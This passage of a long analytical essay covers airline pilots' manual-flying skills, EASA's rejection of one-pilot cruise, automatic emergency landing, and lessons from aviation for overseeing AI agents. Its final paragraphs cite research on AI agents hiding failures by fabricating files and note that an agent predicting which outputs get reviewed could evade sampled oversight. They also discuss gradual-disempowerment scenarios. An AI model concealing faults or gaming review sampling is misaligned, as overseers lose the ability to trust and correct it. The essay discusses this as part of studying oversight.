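Congress ordered the metrics that the FAA had resisted seven months earlier, but section 2102 did not require airlines to report how much their pilots flew by hand.

The airlines' deadline for the new training was 12 March 2019. Fifteen days later, the department's inspector general told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA had "taken steps" to emphasise manual flying and monitoring, as his office had recommended, and called for continued vigilance (Scovel, 2019, *Perspectives on Overseeing the Safety of the U.S. Air Transportation System*). He did not say that the FAA now knew whether pilots practised enough. It was too early to judge the results of the rule, since pilots already in service had another year to complete the recurrent training.

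Scovel also pointed out that the FAA had allowed pilots to train for the 737 MAX in existing simulators, which by the agency's own account did not fully replicate the aircraft. No US airline had a MAX simulator at the time. An airline could therefore complete the required exercises on time without its MAX pilots practicing in a simulator that fully matched their aircraft.

After the two MAX crashes, the inspector general's office also surveyed 50 randomly selected foreign aviation authorities in countries that operate Boeing aircraft, and 29 replied (*FAA Has Opportunities To Better Inform International Pilot Training for Boeing Aircraft*, 2022). Most of the 29 required training in the scenarios the FAA had suggested, and 15 added others, such as aircraft failures. Twenty-two required airlines to have a policy on managing automation, which the FAA did not require.

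These answers show that the training requirements had spread well beyond the United States, at least on paper. The figure for automation policies is harder to interpret, because an airline can use such a policy to tell pilots either to disconnect the autopilot regularly or to leave it on. The pilots also started with different levels of experience. In 18 of the 29 countries, a first officer could begin with a licence that requires as little as 240 hours, so an exercise that refreshes an experienced pilot's skill might be a new first officer's first real practice. The auditors left the FAA's process for setting US airlines' training requirements to a future audit.

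### Whether pilots fly by hand more

In 2016 the FAA had no method for determining how often airline pilots flew manually, and it had not checked whether its 2013 alert had changed anything. In 2019 Scovel was still citing the officials' unverified 90 percent estimate.

Flight recorders store when the autopilot is on, so an airline can directly measure how much its pilots fly by hand. Minutes or approaches flown by hand per pilot are a better measure than the percentage of flight time, which can fall when an airline adds longer routes, even if every pilot practises as much as before. A pilot who flies by hand for 12 minutes flies 10 percent of a two-hour flight manually, but only 5 percent of a four-hour one.

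Average manual flying time can also be misleading. If ten enthusiasts in a group of 100 pilots each add 30 minutes a month, the average rises by three minutes, but the other 90 get no extra practice. An airline would need to count raw-data flying separately from flying with the flight director, since following the director gives pilots less practice in manual flying skills.

Surveying pilots is easier but less reliable. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 80 percent of the pilots in Gillen's study said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. At 2,000 feet per minute, climbing to that height and descending from it takes a total of ten minutes, excluding level flight near the airport. The Associated Press figure was about three minutes of hand-flying per flight. The two numbers come from different groups, and some pilots may have meant only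 the climb, but the gap is a reason to check surveys against recorded data.

Even an airline that encouraged manual flying could end up with less of it. By the time of the audit, the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 satellite-based procedures that rely on automation. Between 2010 and 2013, seven of the ten busiest US airports significantly increased the number of satellite-based arrival routes in use. The auditors expected opportunities for manual flying to keep shrinking. Given this trend, the reforms might count as a modest success if they kept a pilot's amount of practice constant.

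### The dispute over practice on passenger flights

Some airlines say pilots should not practise hand-flying on passenger flights, because the autopilot flies more precisely and leaves the crew more attention for traffic, radio calls and checklists. Two of the nine airlines in the 2016 audit discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments.

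The usual reply is that pilots don't have to practice hand-flying in bad weather or at a crowded airport. The FAA's 2017 advice, the subject of Werfelman's *Maintaining Manual Skills* (2017), lets the crew choose when to practice. A crew might hand-fly a quiet morning arrival and leave the autopilot on for a busy one that evening.

The airline with the "low-threat" rule appeared to have adopted this compromise, but its senior managers told the auditors that its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in a low-threat environment. In practice, the policy almost ruled out the hand-flying it was meant to permit. An airline could check its own policy for this flaw by counting how many of its flights meet the conditions for hand-flying.

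Whether practice is worth the risk depends on how much danger it adds, how often pilots need the skill, and how much the practice helps. Suppose a pilot is the pilot flying on 150 flights a year and practises on 12 of them. Suppose also that an emergency requiring good manual flying occurs once in 100,000 flights, and that practice reduces the chance of a crash in that emergency from 10 percent to 5 percent. The expected benefit over a year is:

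150 × (1 ÷ 100,000) × 0.05 = 0.000075 accidents prevented

Spread over 12 practice flights, this is about one accident prevented per 160,000 practice flights, or about 6 per million. Practice would do more harm than good only if it added more risk than that. This threshold is more than twice the total accident rate of US two-person jet crews in the 1970s, so the added risk from hand-flying in good conditions would be well below it.

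However, these inputs are guesses. If such emergencies are ten times rarer, the threshold falls to one accident in 1.6 million practice flights, and the answer is much less obvious. The calculation supports practising in quiet conditions because they reduce the risk, but they may also make the practice less useful, since a pilot who has only hand-flown on calm days has not learned to do it under pressure.

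Simulator practice puts no passengers at risk, and an instructor can add a crosswind or a failed instrument. But simulator time is expensive, and a session every few months cannot replace frequent practice. It makes sense for pilots to practice ordinary handling on passenger flights and emergencies in simulators. An airline that forbids such practice on passenger flights should have to show that it provides enough simulator time.

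### What a test of the training would need

The 2016 audit cites a 2013 NASA study, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, which presented pilots with abnormal events both in the predictable form common in airline training and in less predictable conditions. The study found that what pilots learn from predictable events may not carry over well to real flights. This is a serious problem for any evaluation that relies on pass rates, because practice can raise them without improving how pilots handle a surprise.

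A convincing trial of upset training would randomly assign pilots to the new exercises or to an equal amount of other simulator practice, then test both groups with an unexpected upset. Without the comparison group, researchers could not separate the effect of the exercises from that of extra simulator time. The upset would also have to differ from the training examples, or the trial would only test whether pilots remembered a routine.

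How long after training pilots are tested matters as much as what the test covers. If the benefit of training halved every six months, only a sixteenth would remain when US pilots repeated most of the exercises 24 months later. If it halved every two years, half would remain. A test the day after training could not distinguish between these rates, so researchers would have to test separate groups after, for example, six, 12 and 24 months. Testing the same pilots repeatedly would give them extra practice and make the benefit seem to last longer than it does.

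The pandemic interrupted many pilots' flying for months, so they lost practice with the automation as well as without it. Worse performance on their return would therefore show the effect of not flying, rather than of flying mostly on autopilot. A useful study of this skill loss would need simulator results for the same pilots from before the break and from their return, before any refresher training. It could then compare short absences with long ones.

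### Why accident counts can't settle it

Scovel noted in his testimony that the Southwest Airlines engine failure of April 2018 caused the first passenger death on a US airline since the Colgan crash of February 2009. Because US airlines had no passenger deaths for most of the decade before the training deadline, the new exercises could not reduce that number further.

Passenger deaths are an incomplete measure because they leave out cargo flights. In August 2013 a UPS Airbus A300 crashed near the airport in Birmingham, Alabama, and the NTSB found that neither pilot had properly monitored the altitude on the final approach. Even with cargo accidents included, there are very few cases.

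Suppose that, without the new training, US airlines would have one fatal loss-of-control accident every ten years, and that the training halves this risk. In the seven and a half years from March 2019, the chance of having no such accident would be:

- 47 percent if the training had no effect (e^−0.75)
- 69 percent if it halved the risk (e^−0.375)

A clean record would therefore be only about one and a half times as likely with effective training as with useless training. Even if the training eliminated these accidents, it would take 30 years without one before the chance of such a record under the old risk fell to 5 percent. A single crash would prove just as little, since crashes could still happen after training that halved the risk.

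Worldwide figures include more accidents, but they mix countries that changed their training rules at different times. The EU's upset-recovery course became compulsory in December 2019, months before the pandemic cut air traffic and disrupted pilots' practice. Airlines were also replacing older aircraft during this period. A fall in the worldwide accident rate after 2019 could come from any of these changes.

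Less serious events happen more often, so researchers have more to count. An airline with 500,000 flights a year and one low-speed event in every 10,000 would record about 50. A fall to 25 the next year would be hard to attribute to chance. But hand-flying may cause more small deviations while improving pilots' ability to recover from large ones. An airline that counted only deviations could conclude that a successful programme had failed, so it would also need to record how quickly and correctly pilots responded.

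### Complaints that skills are still declining

Officials continued to treat dependence on automation as an unsolved problem. AVweb's *FAA Wants Action On Declining Pilot Skills* describes a brief in which the FAA asked ICAO to address it, arguing that some pilots had never adequately learned manual control and others had not maintained it. In July 2022, more than three years after the US training deadline, the FAA was leading an ICAO working group on the subject.

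In October 2026 Captain Mohan Ranganathan, an aviation safety consultant and former Boeing instructor, said in an interview that pilots relied too much on automation and were gradually losing their manual skills. The New Indian Express published his opinion in *Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills* (2026), after a violent incident in a Flydubai cockpit. In support, he recalled a discussion 15 years earlier in which the head of the Flight Safety Foundation had quoted an FAA specialist on the decline. That discussion took place before airlines had to provide any of the new training, so it cannot show whether the training has failed.

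## Proposals for one-pilot airliners and automatic emergency landing

While the FAA was urging airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, manufacturers were working on airliners that would need fewer pilots. Airbus and Dassault asked EASA to review the idea, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. In 2023 EASA began work on rules that would let a pilot fly a large airliner alone during cruise. Airlines had already removed the radio operator, the navigator and the flight engineer from the cockpit, but this change would remove a pilot.

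EASA's current rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet in commercial service, and of any other commercial aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. Under one proposal, extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots would still fly the take-off, climb, descent and landing. During cruise, one could leave to sleep for up to two and a half hours while the other flew alone with the autopilot on. Pilots can already nap during cruise, but for 45 minutes at most. A more ambitious proposal, single-pilot operations, would put only one pilot in the cockpit for the whole flight.

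### What would have to replace the second pilot

Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed the cruise proposal for EASA. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, did the same for single-pilot flights. The substitutes they discuss are these:

| What the second pilot does | One pilot in cruise | One pilot for the whole flight |
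|---|---|---|
| Checks the other's entries and decisions | Computer checks of predictable tasks; self-checks for the rest | The same, or checks by an operator on the ground |
| Shares the work | More automation; waking the resting pilot | More automation; help from the ground |
| Takes over from an incapacitated colleague | A monitoring system wakes the resting pilot while the autopilot keeps the aircraft stable | Automatic flight and landing, or control from the ground |

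Cross-checking is the hardest of these to replace. A computer could compare a typed altitude with a controller's digital message, but it could not check every judgement, such as whether and where to divert. Pilots who check their own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Zon and Roelen found no technical or procedural solution.

Waking the resting pilot does not help immediately either, because people think less clearly just after waking. Zon and Roelen cite research in which this state, called sleep inertia, lasted up to 35 minutes. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically stay conscious enough to act for only 15 to 30 seconds, so a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask within that time.

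A monitoring system would have to notice an incapacitated pilot about as fast as a second pilot does. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. A flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes would find the problem after seven and a half minutes on average, and a cargo flight may have no attendants. Cameras can track blinking and eyelid closure, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere.

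False alarms would be a problem too. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck estimate the rate of medical incapacitation in flight at 0.45 cases per 10 million hours, or about one case every 22 million hours. A detector that gave one false alarm every 10,000 hours would give more than 2,000 for each real case. Even if incapacitation were 20 times more common, false alarms would outnumber real cases by about 100 to one, and each would wake a pilot unnecessarily.

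Tiredness is much more common than collapse. In a survey for the EASA project, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include severe fatigue. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) describes a later survey of 7,200 European pilots, in which 76.8 percent reported at least one microsleep while flying in the previous four weeks. The true rate could be well below that, because the survey covered the busy summer season and was published by the European Cockpit Association (ECA), a pilots' union body that campaigns on fatigue. Even a much lower rate could be a serious problem for a pilot alone at the controls.

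### EASA's simulator experiments

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes tests in which nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The captain left the cockpit and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone. Each crew had to deal with a passenger who became gradually more ill on the way to Buenos Aires and with the failure of two hydraulic systems. The lone pilot could call the captain, who returned after about two minutes. To allow for sleep inertia, the captain was not supposed to act or take part in decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

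In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot began diverting to another airport without waiting for the captain. The crews later changed four of these decisions. One pilot had picked Lisbon without noticing that it had closed because of strong winds, and realised this only when he explained his plan to the captain. In one run, waiting took the aircraft further from airports in the British Isles. Both hydraulic systems were lost and the alert screen displayed an instruction to land as soon as possible, but the pilot flew on towards Iceland until the captain could help.

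The pilots also found it difficult to decide when to call the captain. Four of the nine called after the first or second report about the sick passenger. The other five waited for the fourth, when a doctor on board diagnosed a heart attack and asked for an immediate diversion. Some pilots said afterwards that they would hesitate longer on a real flight, for fear of waking a captain without good reason. Most captains could not sit idle for the full 15 minutes, and in 11 of the 18 runs they started helping early.

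The experiment had no runs with two pilots present throughout, so it cannot show how many of these errors came from flying alone. The captains had spent their break in a briefing room or coffee bar, so they were not actually recovering from sleep. Niedermeier and Buch present the results as a way to find hazards and do not estimate how often those hazards would occur.

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia" and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a study in which five crews arrived at an A320 simulator in Braunschweig at three in the morning. In each crew, the first officer slept in the cockpit while the captain flew. The researchers interrupted three crews after 67 minutes with an airport closure, followed three minutes later by an engine fire. The other two crews completed the planned two and a half hours and faced the same fire about 40 minutes later.

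The interrupted crews dealt with the fire as quickly as the others, but a comparison of three crews with two could miss even a large difference. One of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both pilots' tasks. Captains were more tired and bored during the solo period than before or after it, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

### Why the cruise proposal failed EASA's test

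The proposal had to be at least as safe overall as flying with two pilots. Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate this. EASA published the finding in June 2025 and listed five areas of concern: detecting incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checking and physiological needs. Healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet breaks, and the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for longer than that.

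This finding does not show that one-pilot cruise is dangerous. The researchers used today's cockpits as their reference, and manufacturers had not given them details of the new systems. A manufacturer could fairly object that the study did not test its design. But the manufacturers were asking for the change, and EASA could hardly take account of equipment that nobody had described.

The word "overall" allows another argument for the proposal. A pilot who has slept for two hours might land more safely, which could offset some added risk in cruise. Zon and Roelen could not say whether the proposal would leave pilots better rested.

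In January 2025, before the reports appeared, EASA dropped the aim of writing rules for one-pilot cruise from its plan and turned to "smart cockpit" technology, according to Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*, which draws on reporting by Politico. Workload aids and alertness monitors would first have to be shown to work in cockpits with two pilots. That order makes sense because the second pilot is still there when a new monitor fails, and airlines can count its false alarms on real flights.

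### Who wants fewer pilots

Airlines want to save money. A flight longer than one crew's permitted hours can need four pilots, and the cruise proposal could reduce that number. Supporters also point to pilot shortages and to how little usually happens in cruise. Airbus worked with Cathay Pacific on Project Connect, which aimed to have one pilot in the cockpit most of the time on long flights by 2025. Lufthansa ran trials but had no plans to adopt the practice, according to Forbes BiH.

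The savings depend on a further change in the rules. Assuming that legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, Zon and Roelen expected extra costs for equipment and training but no economic benefit. If regulators counted the time one pilot flies alone as rest for the other, airlines could fly further with two pilots. But then waking the resting pilot might make the planned destination legally unreachable. Pilots in the A350 experiment worried about this because it would give them a strong reason not to ask for help.

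Pilots' unions oppose both proposals. ECA's president, Tanja Harter, found little to welcome in EASA's new plan, because it still mentioned one-pilot cruise and she expected manufacturers to keep pressing for it. After the June report, ECA said the idea had stalled for now, according to Flyer. The unions are defending jobs as well as safety, but the EASA research supports their main technical objection.

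AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) attributes EASA's pause partly to pressure from unions such as ALPA, and predicts that Airbus will continue its research. EASA itself cites safety and the need for better cockpit technology, and has not ruled out new crew arrangements in the longer term.

### One pilot for the whole flight

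Single pilots already fly some small business jets, including the Cessna Citation 525 and the HondaJet. Regulators accept a higher risk of failure in such aircraft, partly because they carry few people. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck therefore ruled out applying the same rules to airliners without new equipment.

In accident data from 1980 to 1989, US charter and similar on-demand flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation, with 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The charter aircraft were smaller and had older equipment than a future single-pilot airliner would, so the comparison overstates the danger of such an airliner, but the airlines' record sets a high standard for whatever replaces the second pilot.

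An operator on the ground could help, but this would reduce staffing only if each operator looked after several flights at once. The operator would mostly watch, then suddenly have to understand one aircraft's emergency. The radio link would also have to resist failure and attack. Assigning one operator to each flight would avoid the divided attention but would not reduce staffing.

The other substitute is an aircraft that can finish the flight by itself. If the pilot collapsed during take-off or landing, it would have to detect this almost instantly, then continue or abandon the take-off, choose an airport and land. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck point out that such an aircraft is close to autonomous. Its pilot would spend most flights monitoring, which people do poorly, and would be there mainly to make decisions in situations the designers had not foreseen.

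### Automatic emergency landing

Some small aircraft can already land themselves in an emergency. The best-known system is Garmin's Autoland. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start itself if it detects signs that the pilot can no longer fly. It selects a nearby runway that has a satellite-guided approach, taking into account distance, runway length, wind, weather, terrain and remaining fuel. It then flies there, broadcasts its planned actions by radio, lands and brakes to a stop. A pilot who is able to fly can cancel it by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

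Garmin confirmed the first use of Autoland in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop built in 1984, lost cabin pressure on its way from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Its owner had added Autoland that February, according to King Air Magazine. Flying's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the system activated by itself at 23,000 feet. Both pilots were conscious and put on oxygen masks. After some confusion, they let Autoland continue because the flying conditions were complex, and they monitored it as it landed the aircraft safely. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, quotes the operator's praise for the pilots' judgement.

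The landing shows that the system works outside tests, but two pilots were ready to step in, so it does not show that the system can rescue passengers whose pilot has collapsed. It also shows that detecting an emergency is different from detecting an incapacitated pilot, because Autoland took control from people who could still fly. This was acceptable because they could take back control with one button.

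Autoland also has a lower standard to meet in a small aircraft than it would in an airliner. If the only pilot collapses, the passengers will probably die without Autoland, so a system that worked nine times in ten would save most of them. An airliner already has a second pilot, and replacing that pilot with the same system could mean a crash in one of every ten incapacitations.

### Certifying functions that learn from data

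The Trident airliner landed automatically in 1965 without machine learning. But recognising a drowsy face or a runway in camera images probably requires it, because nobody can write down a complete rule for what either looks like. Engineers instead train a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, on labelled images until its answers are accurate enough.

Regulators certify conventional autopilot software largely by checking how engineers developed it. Engineers write particular lines of code to meet each requirement, such as holding altitude within 65 feet, and test those lines against it. This does not catch every flaw, but investigators could find the one behind Qantas 72 and Airbus could correct it. In a neural network, no single line or number corresponds to "eyes closed", so an engineer can read every number and still not know how the network will respond to someone wearing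 unusual glasses.

Testing alone cannot show that a neural network is safe enough. To show with 95 percent confidence that a function fails dangerously less than once in 10 million hours, engineers would need about 30 million hours without such a failure. That is more than the A330 and A340 fleets had flown when the ATSB investigated Qantas 72. The testing would also have to represent real conditions, and retraining the network could invalidate earlier results.

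EASA's 2024 guidance proposes a method called learning assurance. Developers must define the conditions in which the function will work, show that the training data cover them, and test the network on separate data. They must also show how it behaves near the edges of those conditions, and give pilots enough explanation to use its output properly. The guidance covers functions that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more independent ones for later. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, which are harder to certify because their behaviour can change after approval.

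Conventional software can also limit what a learned function does. Several pilots in the A350 experiment wanted a system that would suggest where to divert. If a neural network ranked the airports, ordinary code could reject any that were closed or had too short a runway. A drowsiness detector is harder to check because no simple calculation can confirm that a pilot is awake. The detector could instead prompt the pilot to press a button, as similar devices do in trains, but this would interrupt alert pilots.

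## What the aviation record says about delegating work to AI

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, began comparing AI with the autopilot soon after chatbots came into wide use. Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, drew four warnings from aviation: people watch reliable machines poorly, take over badly when they have lost track of what is happening, lose skills they no longer use, and trust a machine's output too readily. They were writing about general-purpose AI, which can produce text or code on almost any topic. Later writers extended the comparison to AI agents, which use other software and carry out many steps on their own.

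### How much carries over

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that the problems Bainbridge described remain as long as people have to correct a system, whatever technique it uses. Endsley adds two problems that airline pilots mostly escaped. Even developers often don't know which features of a situation a trained network relies on, and users' understanding of a system that keeps learning can go out of date. The 777's hold mode was obscure, but it worked the same way every day, and an engineer could explain it.

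Medicine provides the closest evidence that AI has a similar effect on skill. After hospitals introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent before. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), by clinicians and Lufthansa flight safety staff, describes this as a possible sign that doctors had come to depend on the AI. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cautions that the colonoscopy study was observational, so different patients or less effort could also explain the drop.

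Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why a better tool can leave people worse prepared. A skilled reviewer catches errors that an automatic checker misses. As the checker improves, extra practice prevents fewer errors, so the organisation pays for less of it. In their example, an organisation with a mediocre checker detects 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75 percent when it first fails. An organisation with the best checker detects 99.3 percent while the checker works but only 21.5 percent when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped routine practice altogether. The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it to reduce expected costs. Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the example shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure its size in any real workplace.

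### A much faster change

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) question whether people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives users results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt.

Delegation to AI can happen quickly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That change took about 15 months, while US airlines had more than five years, from November 2013 to March 2019, just to introduce the exercises in the FAA's training rule.

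The figure is self-reported by a company that sells Claude. It measures who wrote the code, not who decided what to build or how carefully anyone checked it, and a company that develops AI is probably an extreme case. But the speed of the change matters for skill, because programmers whose work changed within 15 months had already learned to program without much help from AI, much as the first 767 pilots had learned to fly by hand. A weakness in skill would show up later, in people who never learned to do the work unaided, a problem Ong and colleagues call "never skilling".

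Retraining people after a problem appears may also be too slow. Suppose reviewers lose 10 percent of their skill each month and new training takes effect in the fourth month. By Gan and Gan's accounting, the organisation must start with 1.37 times the minimum skill it needs (1 ÷ 0.9³) to avoid falling below that minimum before then.

### Accident investigations

Public investigations exposed the weaknesses in cockpit automation. After the Asiana 214 crash, the NTSB's interviews showed that even the airline's instructors misunderstood the autothrottle. The investigators worked for neither the airline nor the regulator. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems in use, considers this separation essential because, without it, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

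The European Union's AI Act includes a framework for reporting incidents that partly matches, in law, the system used in aviation. It lacks two features that encourage candour in aviation: independent investigators, and reports that are kept separate from questions of liability. *Beyond Training* cites a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to add both.

AI incidents are also harder to detect than airliner crashes, because a wrong figure in a report may never be noticed. An agent's explanation of its reasoning may not match what caused its actions, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking its summaries against the raw logs, which are the nearest equivalent to a flight recorder.

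### Licences, tests and simulators

Because pilots were licensed, regulators knew who needed to be able to fly by hand and had a way to reach them. When the FAA decided that airline pilots should practise full stalls, it could require all of them to do so. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) proposed similar licences for people who build AI and for officials and executives who use it. Licensing every user makes little sense when people also use AI for everyday tasks such as planning holidays, but licensing could work for particular jobs.

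The AI Act comes closest to this for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the law doesn't specify how those people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could do the work without it.

Doctors are licensed, but few are repeatedly tested on their unaided skill. Ong and colleagues cite one of the few exceptions, the UK's diabetic eye screening programme, which regularly measures how accurately its staff read images. They suggest a minimum amount of practice without AI, possibly with quotas. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* likewise recommends that surgeons maintain their competence without AI and have it assessed periodically. The FAA advised airlines against quotas that lacked scientific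 support, and the same objection applies to quotas for doctors, since nobody has established how many unaided cases a doctor needs.

US nuclear regulators require reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to remain active. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision. Gan and Gan would base such rules on performance, requiring reviewers to show how many errors they can still detect alone.

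AI users could test human oversight more easily than airlines can. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. An airline can't plant a false altitude on a passenger flight, but a software company can remove a planted bug before the code reaches a customer.

Planted errors also give reviewers a rough substitute for a flight simulator, where instructors inject faults for pilots to practise diagnosing. According to Ong and colleagues, the EU requires 48 hours of such training every three years. Instructors can choose from a list of known faults, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the ways an agent may fail, because it is designed to work without step-by-step instructions. Reviewers might become good at finding the kinds of error that are planted but still miss others, as pilots can when they train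 on familiar simulator exercises.

It is also unclear how much practice would be enough. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) proposes a course with weekly quizzes and deliberate errors for students who use AI agents, but acknowledges that pilots' manual skills decayed despite far more training. In most of the airline studies, researchers inferred that decay from pilots' current performance, so the comparison is a reason to test the course but doesn't show that it will fail.

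### Certification and defined functions

The FAA certifies each aircraft design against specific requirements. Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, developers trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement counts as a defect even if it works. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) states that a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours, and finds no comparable numerical limit in AI regulation.

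Certification did little to reveal that pilots were losing skill, because it assessed aircraft one type at a time. But it kept the equipment stable. The 777's autothrottle had been in service for 18 years when the NTSB examined it, so the board's findings still applied to the fleet. A finding about an AI model may apply for a much shorter time if the developer soon replaces or retrains the model.

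Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, accepts that the aviation software standard DO-178C cannot certify a learned system, and proposes applying the standard's discipline to the written instructions that govern an AI system. The instructions would have to state what counts as success, how someone will check it, and when the instructions expire. This would make reviews easier, but complete instructions don't guarantee that a model will follow them. Zietsman also reports that 37 percent of such documents fall below a quality threshold, but that threshold comes from a framework the paper promotes.

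Pilots can check the limits of an automated system when its functions are defined. For example, they may not use an automatic landing system above its maximum crosswind. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes similar limits for general AI, borrowing from developers of self-driving cars, who describe the conditions in which a car should operate. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), however, calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because each new use adds hazards, and concludes that many safety-critical jobs need simpler systems.

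Even a function specified in advance can fail when it is needed. Gawron describes a DC-9 wind-shear warning that switched off for seven seconds while the flaps were moving. In July 1994, a DC-9 met severe wind shear near Charlotte while its warning was off, and crashed. Engineers can find and change a rule like this, but an AI agent's mistake may not come from any single rule.

### Reasons for encouragement

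On a hopeful reading, aviation found its problems and partly corrected them while flying kept getting safer. Ong and colleagues conclude that skill loss from automation is predictable and reversible if people actively address it. The airlines that had copilots practise before moving from the L-1011 to older aircraft thought this had solved the problem.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* offers a broader version of this optimism. It predicts that AI will enter safety-critical work slowly because testing and regulation limit its use. The essay lists early aviation among the industries where companies competed at the expense of safety until regulation made them bear the costs, and also notes that aviation regulators have held AI to existing safety standards. EASA's refusal to approve one-pilot cruise fits that account.

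There is stronger evidence that aviation discovered the loss of manual flying skill than that it corrected it. Regulators changed the training, but no one has shown that airline pilots now fly better by hand. Making companies pay for accidents may not be enough to preserve skill, because losing it costs them nothing until the tool fails. The managers in Gan and Gan's paper deliberately let skill decline. In the model, requiring the organisation with the best checker to detect at least half of all errors during any failure would add about 15 percent to its costs. That could be reasonable, but someone outside the organisation would probably have to insist on the requirement.

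*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that people asked to approve every AI action will become a "rubber stamp" or lose out to less careful competitors, so it favors audits, automatic stops, reversible actions and monitoring that calls people in when needed. Research on pilots' monitoring supports its case against relying on such approval. Calling people in, however, helps only if they can still do the work. The Air France 447 copilots knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but they still lost control of the aircraft.

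### Reasons for doubt

Aviation was slow to protect pilots' manual flying skills, and its reforms followed fatal accidents. Edwards asked in 1977 how pilots would keep these skills. Congress made stall and upset training compulsory only after the Colgan crash, and US airlines did not have to comply with the new rule until 2019. Ong and colleagues say that reforms were embedded by the late 1990s, but that date is too early for manual flying, which the FAA began encouraging only in 2013.

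Airlines had early warnings about automation and mostly carried on, so AI's users may not correct problems sooner just because they have the aviation record to learn from. The colonoscopy study suggests that measuring unaided performance is a better way to speed up correction. Researchers could see a fall in doctors' unaided detection rates without waiting for a disaster. Few offices keep a comparable measure for their staff.

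Some AI-safety writers fear a loss of influence that extends far beyond one profession. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government, even if no AI system seeks power, because machines become the more competitive choice in almost every role. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice the small losses until they have given up their authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people can keep formal authority after they have lost real influence. Captains experienced a mild version of this, since they kept the same legal authority but got less practice at using it.

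Mild dependence on automation may not lead to permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose every realistic means of reversing it, and denies that dependence must lead to this. Aviation kept such means, including instructors, flying schools and, on most systems, a disconnect switch. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, which assume that AI will progress without interruption. One-pilot cruise shows that a regulator can interrupt a particular use of automation. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if many professions became dependent at once and regulators and investigators relied on the same systems.

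The biggest difference between autopilots and AI agents is that no autopilot had aims of its own. MCAS counteracted the Lion Air pilots' inputs, but it followed a fixed rule and did nothing to conceal its actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents hid failures, for instance by fabricating files. A reviewer who examines one output in ten will see about a tenth of the faults if they occur at random, but may see none if an agent can predict which outputs will be examined. Choosing the outputs unpredictably would help, but only if the reviewer can still recognise a fault.

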